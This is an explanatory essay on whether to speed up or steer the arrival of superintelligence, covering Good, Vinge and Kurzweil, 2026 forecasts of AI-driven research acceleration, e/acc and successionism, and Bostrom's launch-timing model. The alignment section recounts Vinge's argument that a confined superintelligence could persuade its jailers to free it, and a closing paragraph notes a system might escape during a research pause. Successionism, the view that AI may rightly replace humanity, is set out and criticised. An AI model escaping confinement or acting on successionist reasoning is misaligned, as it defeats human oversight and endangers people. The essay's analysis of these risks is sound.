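# Speeding Up or Shaping the Singularity, and What a Good Outcome Would Require

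## What is the singularity, and what would it mean to speed it up or shape it?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and changes the world faster than people can predict or follow. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, for instance by going to infinity. Most accounts have two stages. The first is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. The second is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field. Estimates of the time between the two range from hours to years.

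Many people who take the idea seriously want to influence what happens, but they disagree about how. Acceleration is deliberate action to make advanced AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. Steering is deliberate action to influence what people build, in what order, under whose control and for what purpose, rather than when. A person can coherently want both or neither, though debaters often talk as if everyone had to pick one.

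### From Good to Kurzweil

Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and would at some stage take control (quoted by the futurist David Wood in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*). The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought it would more likely than not arrive before 2000, and he wanted it built.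 His abstract opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four routes: powerful computers, large networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He credited the word to John von Neumann, who said in the 1950s that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. But Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the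 singularity.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularised the singularity with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. *Three AI Futures*, a sceptical opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, summarises his case. He argues that information technology has doubled in performance every two years for more than a century. If the trend holds, he expects computers to pass the Turing test (holding a conversation that people cannot tell from a human's) by 2029 and the singularity to arrive by 2045. In a 2024 sequel, Kurzweil presented the outcome as a merger of humans and machines.

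### Three meanings of one word

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were describing different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The singularity in Good's sense is runaway self-improvement, and whether it happens depends on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose AI capability doubles in twelve months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, which never exceeds 24, so on paper capability becomes infinite within two years. In practice, shortages of chips, energy or experimental results would limit growth first. If every doubling takes twelve months, growth is exponential, and if each takes longer than the last, growth is slower than exponential. In symbols, let capability *C* grow at the rate d*C*/d*t* = *kC*^*p*. Growth is exponential when *p* = 1 and reaches infinity in finite time when *p* is above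 1. (The halving example is *p* = 2.) The dispute is over whether AI will speed up AI research enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems.

Researchers have begun to measure how much AI progress has sped up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the central result: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, which *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI.

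Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread he still adds to. He points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Nobody credited AI agents with that jump, because agents were too weak then. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025 and looks much the same on the charts, so it may be the same one-off gain arriving later. This is a serious objection to the 80% figure, though not to the doubling itself.

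Vinge used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails, "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Taken strictly, this would make steering pointless, because people can't aim for an outcome they can't foresee. Transpolitica offers a more modest version, in which we can know how much is at stake without knowing the details. If a terrorist wires a nuclear bomb to a radioactive trigger, no one can say when it will explode, but the explosion will clearly be devastating. Vinge himself left room for people to influence how the singularity starts. He wrote that even the largest avalanche has a small trigger and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", although he admitted that the right nudge may not be clear.

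Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a steepening curve of growth. An exponential curve has no special point on it, so the usual argument gets its date from a comparison with the brain. If the trend continues, a $1,000 computer would match all human brains combined around 2045. Transpolitica objects that transistors are shrinking more slowly than before, that software breakthroughs follow no smooth curve, and that the trend depends on a stable society. *Three AI Futures* also questions whether intelligence is computable at all. The article dismisses the idea that language models are anywhere near AGI, but that dismissal has held up poorly. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

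Progress can also accelerate without any runaway. Vinge described a world of very powerful hardware in which nothing ever "woke up" and people lived through a golden age that was also the end of progress.

### What there is to choose

"Speeding up the singularity" and "shaping" it are loose phrases. Between them they cover four separate choices.

News coverage focuses on when the singularity will arrive, a date that money, chips and regulation can all move. The length of the transition is a separate variable. Vinge cites a Greg Bear story in which the major changes take hours, while Transpolitica allows up to a decade. An early, slow transition could give governments more time to react than a late, sudden one, so someone worried about disruption might reasonably prefer the earlier date.

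Shaping the singularity can also mean influencing the order in which technologies arrive. Tools for reading and monitoring an AI system's behaviour could arrive before or after systems that do AI research unaided. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist that would set this order by having developers hold at agreed limits until their ability to monitor AI catches up.

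The last choice is who controls the result, and for what purpose. The same machine on the same date could serve a company, a government, a broad public or no human at all. Vinge noted that merely amplifying individuals' intelligence might produce "a rather sinister elite". Transpolitica quotes the science fiction writer David Brin, whose test for a "positive singularity" includes letting ordinary people join in the advances without forcing anyone to.

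Vinge doubted that anyone could choose when the singularity happens. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a ban only ensures someone else achieves it first. If he was right, people can only try to shape the singularity. If governments or companies can slow down, all four choices are open, and a position on speed doesn't settle the other three.

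People have held nearly every combination of views on speeding up and shaping the singularity. Good wanted the machine early, on condition that it was docile. Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, want an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to make the coming systems safe and expect China to be able to steal the results. Supporters of effective accelerationism, an online movement, want AI as fast as possible and trust competition to deal with the consequences. It is harder to find someone who wants only delay, since people who want delay usually want it for some purpose. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky comes closest. In *Time* magazine in 2023 he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, which would delay the singularity but leave open what anyone should build afterwards.

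| | Steered | Unsteered |
|---|---|---|
| **Faster** | Good: build an ultraintelligent machine early, provided it is docile | Effective accelerationism: build as fast as possible and let competition decide |
| **Slower** | Lifland and colleagues: pause, then agree internationally on how to go on | Yudkowsky (2023): halt all large training runs indefinitely |

Two people in the same column can disagree completely about speed. Good and the AI Futures forecasters, for example, both make safety a condition, but they disagree about whether an early machine is likely to meet it.

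### Alignment, existential risk and whose lives count

Making a machine "docile", in Good's word, is a hard problem. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend, including when it is more capable than the people checking it. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed an alternative, which is to confine the system and examine whatever comes out. Vinge thought this hopeless. If a prisoner thought a million times faster than its jailers, one of their days would give it some 2,700 years of thought, and it could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free it. He was no more hopeful about building rules into the machine's mind, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival. This second argument is about incentives rather than what is technically possible, so it would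 hold even if engineers knew how to write the rules.

Failure could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. A terrible war would not count as an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered from it. Vinge wrote that extinction "may not be the scariest possibility" and asked readers to think of how humans treat animals. If humanity were treated that way permanently, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe even if it survived forever.

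How much weight such a risk deserves depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. On the impersonal view, possible future people count too, even if the choice determines whether they exist.

Suppose a community of 100 people can switch on a superintelligent machine today. There is a 10% chance that it kills everyone, and a 90% chance that each of the 100, and each of 10,000 people born later, lives for another 200 years. If they wait, the 100 live out the 40 years each has left, and their descendants switch on a safer machine, with a 1% chance of losing all 10,000 later lives. Switching on now gives each of the 100 an expected 0.9 × 200 = 180 more years, against 40 for waiting. The later people exist only if the community survives, so on the person-affecting view they don't count,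 and the community should switch on now. The impersonal view, in its simplest form, adds up everyone's years, including theirs. Switching on now then yields 0.9 × 10,100 × 200 = 1,818,000 expected years of life, and waiting yields 4,000 + 0.99 × 10,000 × 200 = 1,984,000, so the community should wait. With fewer than about 780 later people, the impersonal sum also favours switching on now.

### How near it looks in December 2026

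Forecasts have shortened sharply. Lifland and colleagues now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish of them gave the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their biggest single reason for the change was METR's estimate for Anthropic, so the doubts about that estimate also apply to the forecast. Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later training, provides separate evidence of acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham,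 2026), an analysis for METR, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more mundane explanation, which it calls the one to beat, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. Two broader indexes of capability show no such change in trend, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). *Gemini 4 Argon* (Google, 2026), a safety report from October, found that AI had automated some parts of Google DeepMind's research but had not significantly accelerated it end to end. By the end of November, DeepMind's new head was crediting the recovery of its Gemini models to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, as *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (Sina Tech, 2026)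 reported. AI is already doing part of the work of building AI, and a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is a serious possibility, but estimates of the speed-up depend heavily on one company's partly secret data.

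## What is the case for going faster?

Most people who want advanced AI sooner expect it to cure diseases and make the world richer. Others think humanity is in danger without it, or fear that a pause would end the only serious attempt to build it. A much smaller group believes the universe is already heading toward greater intelligence. These arguments are independent, and plenty of people accept one and find another absurd.

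### Lives lost to delay

About 60 million people die every year, most of them from disease. If advanced AI would prevent many of those deaths and end poverty, then delaying it means more people die or stay poor. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI would have prevented, had it existed, "a form of murder". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has pictured AI doing decades of medical research in a few years.

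The doubtful step is from capable AI to treated patients. Someone has to discover a drug, test it in people, get it approved, manufacture it and deliver it. So far AI has mostly shortened discovery.

Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring disease of the lungs, has taken much longer to test than to design. Insilico Medicine used AI both to pick the protein to attack and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety studies in about 18 months, by early 2021. More than four years later, in June 2025, the company and its collaborators published a mid-stage trial in *Nature Medicine*, in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for twelve weeks. By the end, patients taking 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out 98 millilitres more air on average, while those on placebo lost 20. This is promising, but only a larger and longer trial can confirm it.

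Even in an emergency, a new vaccine takes time to reach people. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in two days in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Delivery can also fail long after the science is finished. A measles vaccine has existed since 1963 and costs very little, yet measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year.

All this undercuts promises of quick cures, but it weakens the argument about delay less. Suppose a cure takes four years to discover and eight to test and approve. Instant discovery would cut the wait from twelve years to eight. But if the AI that makes discovery instant arrives a year late, testing starts a year late and the cure arrives a year late. Delay is harmless only where hospitals and regulators already have more candidates than they can test. AI might help there too, by picking better candidates. Roughly nine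 in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI reduced that to seven in ten, the same number of trials would yield three times as many drugs, even if no trial ran faster. We can't know from one small trial of one drug whether AI will do this.

On poverty, Andreessen relies on an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep only about 2% of the value their technology creates and the rest goes to everybody else. The estimate doesn't show how much of that goes to poor people. Many of them have gained from past technology through wages, and Andreessen expects the same again. He appeals to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. In a free market, he says, it "guarantees high employment". But the principle shows only that people will have something to sell, not that their pay will cover food and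 rent once machines can do most work for less. Governments could instead pay people directly out of the new wealth. Andreessen accepts welfare for the vulnerable but rejects a universal basic income because he thinks it "would turn people into zoo animals".

The humanitarian argument also assumes that AI would save people rather than kill them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's companion site, grants that delay would lead to deaths if superintelligence didn't kill "exactly the same people". It calls "now or never" a false dichotomy, since people could take the time to build the technology properly and still have the cures.

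That reply works best if disaster is nearly certain. *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, by the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. At those odds the possible gain to people now alive is still very large, and Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the gamble to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Joe Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, accepts that delay would cost people alive today but still favours restraint. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks a wiser civilisation would slow down considerably as AI became able to transform the world.

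Some of the harm from a pause is avoidable, because pausing the most capable general models needn't stop anyone from using specialised systems to design drugs or read scans. Accelerationists can fairly answer that such systems would save fewer lives than an AI able to do research in every field, but that is the kind of AI that worries Irving.

### Protection from other dangers

Even without superintelligence, engineered pandemics or nuclear war could destroy civilisation in any given year. If a superintelligence would sharply reduce such dangers, then every year of waiting adds risk, and building it early is the cautious choice. Good made a similar argument in 1965, when he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Andreessen lists pandemics and "wartime friendly fire" among the causes of death that AI can fix.

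The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *ASI existential risk*, disputes the premise that superintelligence would reduce these dangers overall. He thinks the fundamental problem is that it would give people raw power and make dangerous technologies much easier to create. An obedient machine that can design a vaccine can probably also design a virus. Nielsen thinks many people dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue machine implausible, and so overlook this danger, which doesn't require one.

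Accelerationists reply that defenders will have AI too, and that defenders outnumber attackers. This is reassuring where defenders can act as fast as attackers. They may not be able to against a new virus, because even if AI designs a vaccine in an hour, people still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

Another difficulty is that some problems cannot be left for an aligned superintelligence to solve. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) point to problems that arise before it is available and opportunities to act that close before then. New weapons developed on the way to superintelligence would be a problem of the first kind. If the period before superintelligence is the most dangerous, reaching it sooner would not help.

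Irving's 50% can be used to estimate how large the other dangers must be for the argument to work. Suppose superintelligence built today has a 50% chance of causing extinction and otherwise ends all other extinction risks. If those other risks come to 0.1% a year, humanity has a 99% chance of surviving a ten-year wait. Waiting then improves the overall odds of survival if ten years of safety work brings the risk from AI below 49.5%, only slightly less than it is today. If the other risks come to 5% a year, the chance of surviving the decade is only 60%, and safety work would have to bring the AI risk below 16.5%. The protective argument is therefore strong for people who think that the present world is extremely dangerous, that AI risk is already small, or that waiting would hardly reduce it, but weak for most others.

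Some people argue that speed would make AI itself safer. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists several versions of this argument among common objections to slowing down. Faster work now might mean fewer sudden jumps in progress. Safety research may also be most useful just before the dangerous system exists, when researchers have something similar to study. But in that case the best plan may be to get close to dangerous AI and then stop, which requires the ability to stop. Carlsmith calls developing that ability "building the brakes". He points out that anyone who opposes restraint, yet admits that humanity might need it to survive, has no plan for surviving if it does.

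### A chance that may not come back

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a pause in AI development could be permanent. It claims that only two forces drive AI forward, the long-run improvement in computer chips (Moore's law) and investment. Chips improve slowly, while investment works quickly but depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. wolajacy argues that a pause would scare investors off and "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress, and that the boom would be hard to restart. The essay reverses the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book to "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and concludes that humanity should go ahead now because "never developing superintelligence is a fate worse than even a moderate existential risk".

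The claim that investment is fragile has some support. *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) reports that more than $3.1 trillion has gone into American AI, and that debt tied to unproven revenues has paid for much of it. But it also suggests that the industry may prosper only by going through a crisis, so a crash would not necessarily end it.

History mostly supports this view. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* summarises the work of the scholar Carlota Perez, who studied railways, steel, electricity, cars and digital communication. In each case she found a speculative bubble and a collapse, after which society absorbed the technology. Trains, for example, stayed in use after early railway investors were ruined.

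Katja Grace's *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), published three weeks before wolajacy's essay, disputes the idea that a halt would be permanent. Grace thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low. She compares people who fear this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. If superintelligence is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

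Nuclear power is an awkward example for Grace. Andreessen recalls that in 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants in the United States by 2000, and the country ended up with about a tenth of that. Public fear and heavy regulation can hold back a useful technology for decades. Still, countries that gave up on nuclear power could burn coal and gas instead. Superintelligence has no similar substitute, so the temptation to resume developing it would be stronger.

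AI progress also depends on ideas, which the account based on chips and money leaves out. Carlsmith observes that research on algorithms is harder to monitor and prevent than access to computing power, and that better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Researchers would probably keep finding better algorithms during a slump, which would make a restart cheaper.

How much a long slump matters depends partly on whose lives count. If a pause delayed superintelligence by a century, the loss might be small on the impersonal view, compared with everything that could follow. But on the person-affecting view, the delay would be nearly as bad as never building superintelligence, because almost everyone alive today would be dead by then. So wolajacy can make a serious case to people now living even if the halt wouldn't be permanent. But this is the humanitarian argument again, and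 the same doubts apply to it.

### The will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began as a slogan on Twitter in May 2022. Its main founder wrote under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him as the physicist Guillaume Verdon. In July 2022, Jezos and the pseudonymous bayeslord (2022) published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They took the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence from the British philosopher Nick Land. Land had described technology and markets as a single process that drives itself, and he expected it eventually to dissolve the human species.

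The founders of e/acc added physics. Jeremy England, a physicist at MIT, had asked how lifelike order could arise in matter that receives energy from outside. He began from the Crooks fluctuation theorem, which compares a microscopic process with exactly the same process run backwards:

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(Δ*S*/*k*)

Here Δ*S* is the total entropy (roughly, disorder) that the forward process produces, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. A process that produces 10*k* of entropy is about 22,000 (e^10) times more likely to run forwards than backwards. When matter keeps changing shape under a steady supply of energy, some changes absorb a lot of that energy and release it as heat, which makes them very hard to undo. Over time, the matter may end up in shapes that are good at absorbing energy from that source. England called this dissipative adaptation.

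In their *Notes*, the founders drew the much larger conclusion that "the universe exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more usable energy and turns it into entropy. In their view, life does this well, intelligent life does it better, and a civilisation spread across the galaxy would do it better still. They argued that people should therefore follow "the will of the universe" and speed the process up.

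The physics does not support this. The theorem compares a process with its reverse, so it doesn't show which of two different futures is more likely. Burning down a forest produces a lot of entropy in an afternoon, but that doesn't make fires more likely than forests. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the principle at the core of e/acc as favouring ever more complex, intelligent and productive life, which goes well beyond the theorem. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, a hostile essay, adds that England's theory is highly speculative and that England never extended it to economics. Even a sympathetic writer, in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, thinks that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

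Even if the physics were right, it would describe only what tends to happen, which isn't always what people ought to bring about. A reader's comment under the Notes illustrates this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her death is "the will of the universe" and her body will feed new life. Her body may well feed new life, but that isn't a reason to let her die. And if the laws of physics guarantee that intelligence will grow, accelerationists don't need to help it. If people can prevent that growth, the laws leave the choice open, and anyone who wants to accelerate has to say why the result would be good.

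An accelerationist could answer that a universe full of knowledge and consciousness is better than an empty one, and many critics of e/acc would agree. But this is a moral premise that the physics doesn't support, and it gives as much reason to protect intelligent life from a botched transition as to hurry.

The *Notes* also contain a more practical argument that doesn't depend on any of this. Society is too complex for planners to predict, so open competition among many experiments will find good uses for a technology better than central control can. The founders cite Fisher's theorem from evolutionary biology, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when its members vary more in fitness. But selection works because the failures die out while the rest of the population survives, and since we have only one planet, a single bad enough experiment could leave no survivors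 to learn from it.

### Replacement by AI

Successionism is the view that AI may rightly replace humanity. Its supporters argue that value lies in intelligence or consciousness, whatever it is made of, and that machines will eventually have more of it than people, so a world of machines would be better than a world of humans. The *Notes* come close to this view. They declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life" and compare attachment to the human form with the old belief that the Earth was the centre of the universe. They add that humans would never have existed if every species had been afraid of its evolutionary offshoots.

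The case for going faster depends heavily on whether the machines would be conscious. A civilisation of highly intelligent machines that felt nothing might contain nothing of value, and Bostrom has listed this as a possible existential catastrophe. The *Notes* dismiss the worry, arguing that "zombie" intelligences would lose to conscious ones in evolutionary competition. But nobody has shown that consciousness helps a machine compete, and a company choosing warehouse software has no reason to prefer a conscious system.

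Even if machine successors were conscious, that would not justify replacing humans. Someone may welcome new kinds of minds and still think it wrong to kill or dispossess the people already here, just as the birth of children doesn't entitle anyone to get rid of their parents. Machines could also live alongside humans, so a successionist would have to show that humans would be in the way, and then explain why human interests should yield.

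Yudkowsky once held a related view. He wrote "Staring into the Singularity" as a teenager, in 1996 according to *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications*, though one reader could find no version older than 2000. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) listed the "technologies, efforts, resources, and actions required to reach the Singularity" and proposed an institution to bring it about. He reasoned that people should build a superintelligence whether or not real moral values exist. If they exist, he argued, the machine will probably discover them, and if they don't, nothing of value can be lost even if it kills everyone.

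Yudkowsky gave this up when he rejected the assumption that a superintelligence would act on the right values. A machine might work out exactly what humans mean by "good" and still pursue something else, because knowing a fact doesn't by itself create a desire to act on it. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his reversal to late 2002, when he looked back at his AI proposals of 1997. He had realised that even if you did everything you were supposed to do, "Nature was still allowed to kill you". The organisation he co-founded in 2000 to build superintelligence is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

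### What became of e/acc

Not all supporters of e/acc were successionists, and its founders did not reject safety work outright. Bayeslord said that they valued "reliability engineering" but wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose", as The New Atlantis reported. Verdon put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at "zero or near zero", according to Truthdig. Someone who thinks the risk is that low can favor faster progress without relying on the argument from thermodynamics.

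Andreessen and Garry Tan, the president of the startup incubator Y Combinator, were among the well-known investors who took up the label. Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 brought a milder version to a larger audience. In it, he defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and borrowed Land's phrase "techno-capital machine", but rejected Land's conclusion that machines would replace humans. He wrote, "All the machines work for us," and imagined a human population of 50 billion or more.

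By 2026 e/acc had largely faded as a named movement. The big London meet-ups had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names, and many people in technology held its practical views without using the label. Turing Church noted that Verdon's company, Extropic, had raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware based on thermodynamics. On January 1, 2026, Andreessen's firm reposted a 2023 podcast, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, under the heading "Perennial".

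## How much risk is worth taking to get there sooner?

Superintelligence could kill everyone, but it could also let people live for centuries. The case for building it soon depends on how likely each outcome is and how much safer it would become if people waited. Two writers have tried to work this out for people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts years of life in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and finds that people should often accept a high risk and a short wait. The economist Charles Jones starts from gains in wealth and is usually far more cautious. Much of their disagreement comes from how much longer they expect people to live.

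### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average, because life expectancy worldwide is about 73 and the median person is a little over 30. With it, medicine would hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At a constant risk, the average time to death is one divided by the yearly risk, which here comes to about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

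(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

The limit is this high because the calculation assumes that superintelligence would let people live 1,400 years. If it gave them 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the treatment. If only one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, the average would be 176 years and the limit 77%.

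The 97% is the break-even level of risk between launching today and never launching, measured in expected years. It is not a level of risk that people should accept, because they could usually launch later instead.

### How long to wait

To find the best launch date, let *m*₀ be the hazard rate (a living person's chance of dying per year) before launch, and let *m*₁ be the rate after a successful launch. On Bostrom's figures, these are 1/40 and 1/1,400. Let *P* be the chance that a launch kills everyone. It starts at *P*₀, and safety work lowers it at a rate *r* a year, so after *t* years it is *P*₀e^(−*rt*).

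Now consider putting the launch off by one more year. The risk falls by about *rP*, which is worth *rP*/*m*₁ years of later life, and people also get the extra year itself, even if the launch then goes badly. Against this, a fraction *m*₀ of people die during the year and miss their 1 − *P* chance of 1/*m*₁ more years. Delay stops paying when the gain and the loss are equal:

*rP*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀(1 − *P*)/*m*₁

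Multiplying by *m*₁ and solving for *P* gives the risk at which to launch:

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*r* + *m*₀)

Bostrom's appendix gets the same answer by a more exact route. It writes expected remaining life as a function of the launch date,

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*)(1 − *P*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁

where the first term counts the years before launch and the second the years after it, and finds where the slope is zero. The starting risk *P*₀ doesn't appear in the target. It affects only how long people must wait to reach it.

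Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls at 10% a year. The target is then 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%, and the risk takes about nine and a half years to fall that far. Under the model, the best choice is to wait that long and then launch, even with a 19% chance of killing everyone. During the wait, 21% of the people alive today die. Someone alive today therefore has a 64% chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 50% if the launch happened at once. Waiting raises average remaining life from 700 years to about 900.

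The rate of safety progress makes a large difference. With a starting risk of 50%, the formula gives these results:

| Yearly fall in risk (*r*) | Time for risk to halve | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | none | 50% |
| 3% | 23 years | 4.1 years | 44% |
| 8% | 8.7 years | 9.6 years | 23% |
| 10% | 6.9 years | 9.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 1.4 years | 4.8 years | 4.6% |
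| 100% | 8 months | 3.0 years | 2.4% |

An early launch is best when progress on safety is either very slow or very fast. At a rate of 1%, waiting a year lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, but 2.5% of people die of other causes in that time, so waiting loses more lives than it saves. At 100%, three years of work lower the risk to 2.4%, leaving little for further work to remove. Waiting longest makes sense at rates in between, where each year of work lowers the risk enough to justify the delay and there is still much left to remove. The one exception at the slow end is a launch that is almost certain to kill everyone and isn't getting any safer. In that case, the model's best option is never to launch.

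### Impatience, caution and the worse off

The basic formula values a year of life in the thirtieth century the same as next year, so Bostrom also tries discounting later years by 3% annually. The 1,400 years then count as about 33 and the 40 years as about 18, which lowers the now-or-never limit from 97% to 44%. In the example, the best wait rises from 9.5 years to 11.6.

A better life after launch, by contrast, shortens the wait. If life after launch is twice as good as life now, the wait in the example, still with discounting, falls to 6.7 years. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the wait would still be 3.4 years, because a person who expects such a life mainly wants the best chance of reaching it. When the improvement is large enough, discounting switches from favouring delay to favouring speed, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

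Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot, even though the average outcome is the number of years they already have. To allow for this, Bostrom assumes that each extra year is worth a little less than the one before, and he bases the size of the effect on studies of how people value length of life. With discounting and a doubling in quality, this lengthens the wait in the example from 6.7 years to about 8.5. He finds that this caution shifts the dates without changing the overall picture.

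The best date also differs from person to person. Under the basic formula, with a 50% starting risk falling at 10% a year, someone with 8 years left to live should want superintelligence launched today, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 13 years. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should move faster. Although poor countries have younger populations, he thinks people there can still expect fewer remaining years on average than people in rich countries.

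This argument depends on what counts as being badly off. Someone who thinks about 70 years is a full life will care most about young people who haven't had one yet, and so will favor waiting longer. Bostrom rejects the idea that 70 years is enough, because he thinks people lose interest in very long lives only when they picture spending them frail and lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their time, but we can't infer from it whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to get more.

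### Hurrying, then pausing

Bostrom also models the idea that safety research works best once researchers can study the real system, and adds that the system could help them. He assumes that safety research advances at a moderate pace until AGI exists, very rapidly for the next few weeks or months, and fast for about another year, with diminishing returns after that.

Suppose a finished system carries a 20% risk. Pausing for half a year to work on it would halve that risk, and each later year of work would lower it by only one more percentage point. About 1.2% of people would die because of the first half-year's delay, but everyone else would be spared a ten-point risk, so that delay is well worth it. After that, 2.5% of people would die for each further year of delay, and the risk would fall by only one point, so the pause should end. In Bostrom's versions of this model, the best pause usually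 lasts between a few months and a few years. If people can also choose how fast to reach AGI, it is often best to hurry there and then pause, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", because safety improves fastest once the system exists.

The model assumes that the danger comes only at launch. But a system capable of killing everyone might also escape while researchers are studying it, which would make the pause dangerous too. The plan also depends on developers being able to pause, and Bostrom admits that the leading ones are only a few months apart, which leaves little time for any of them to pause alone.

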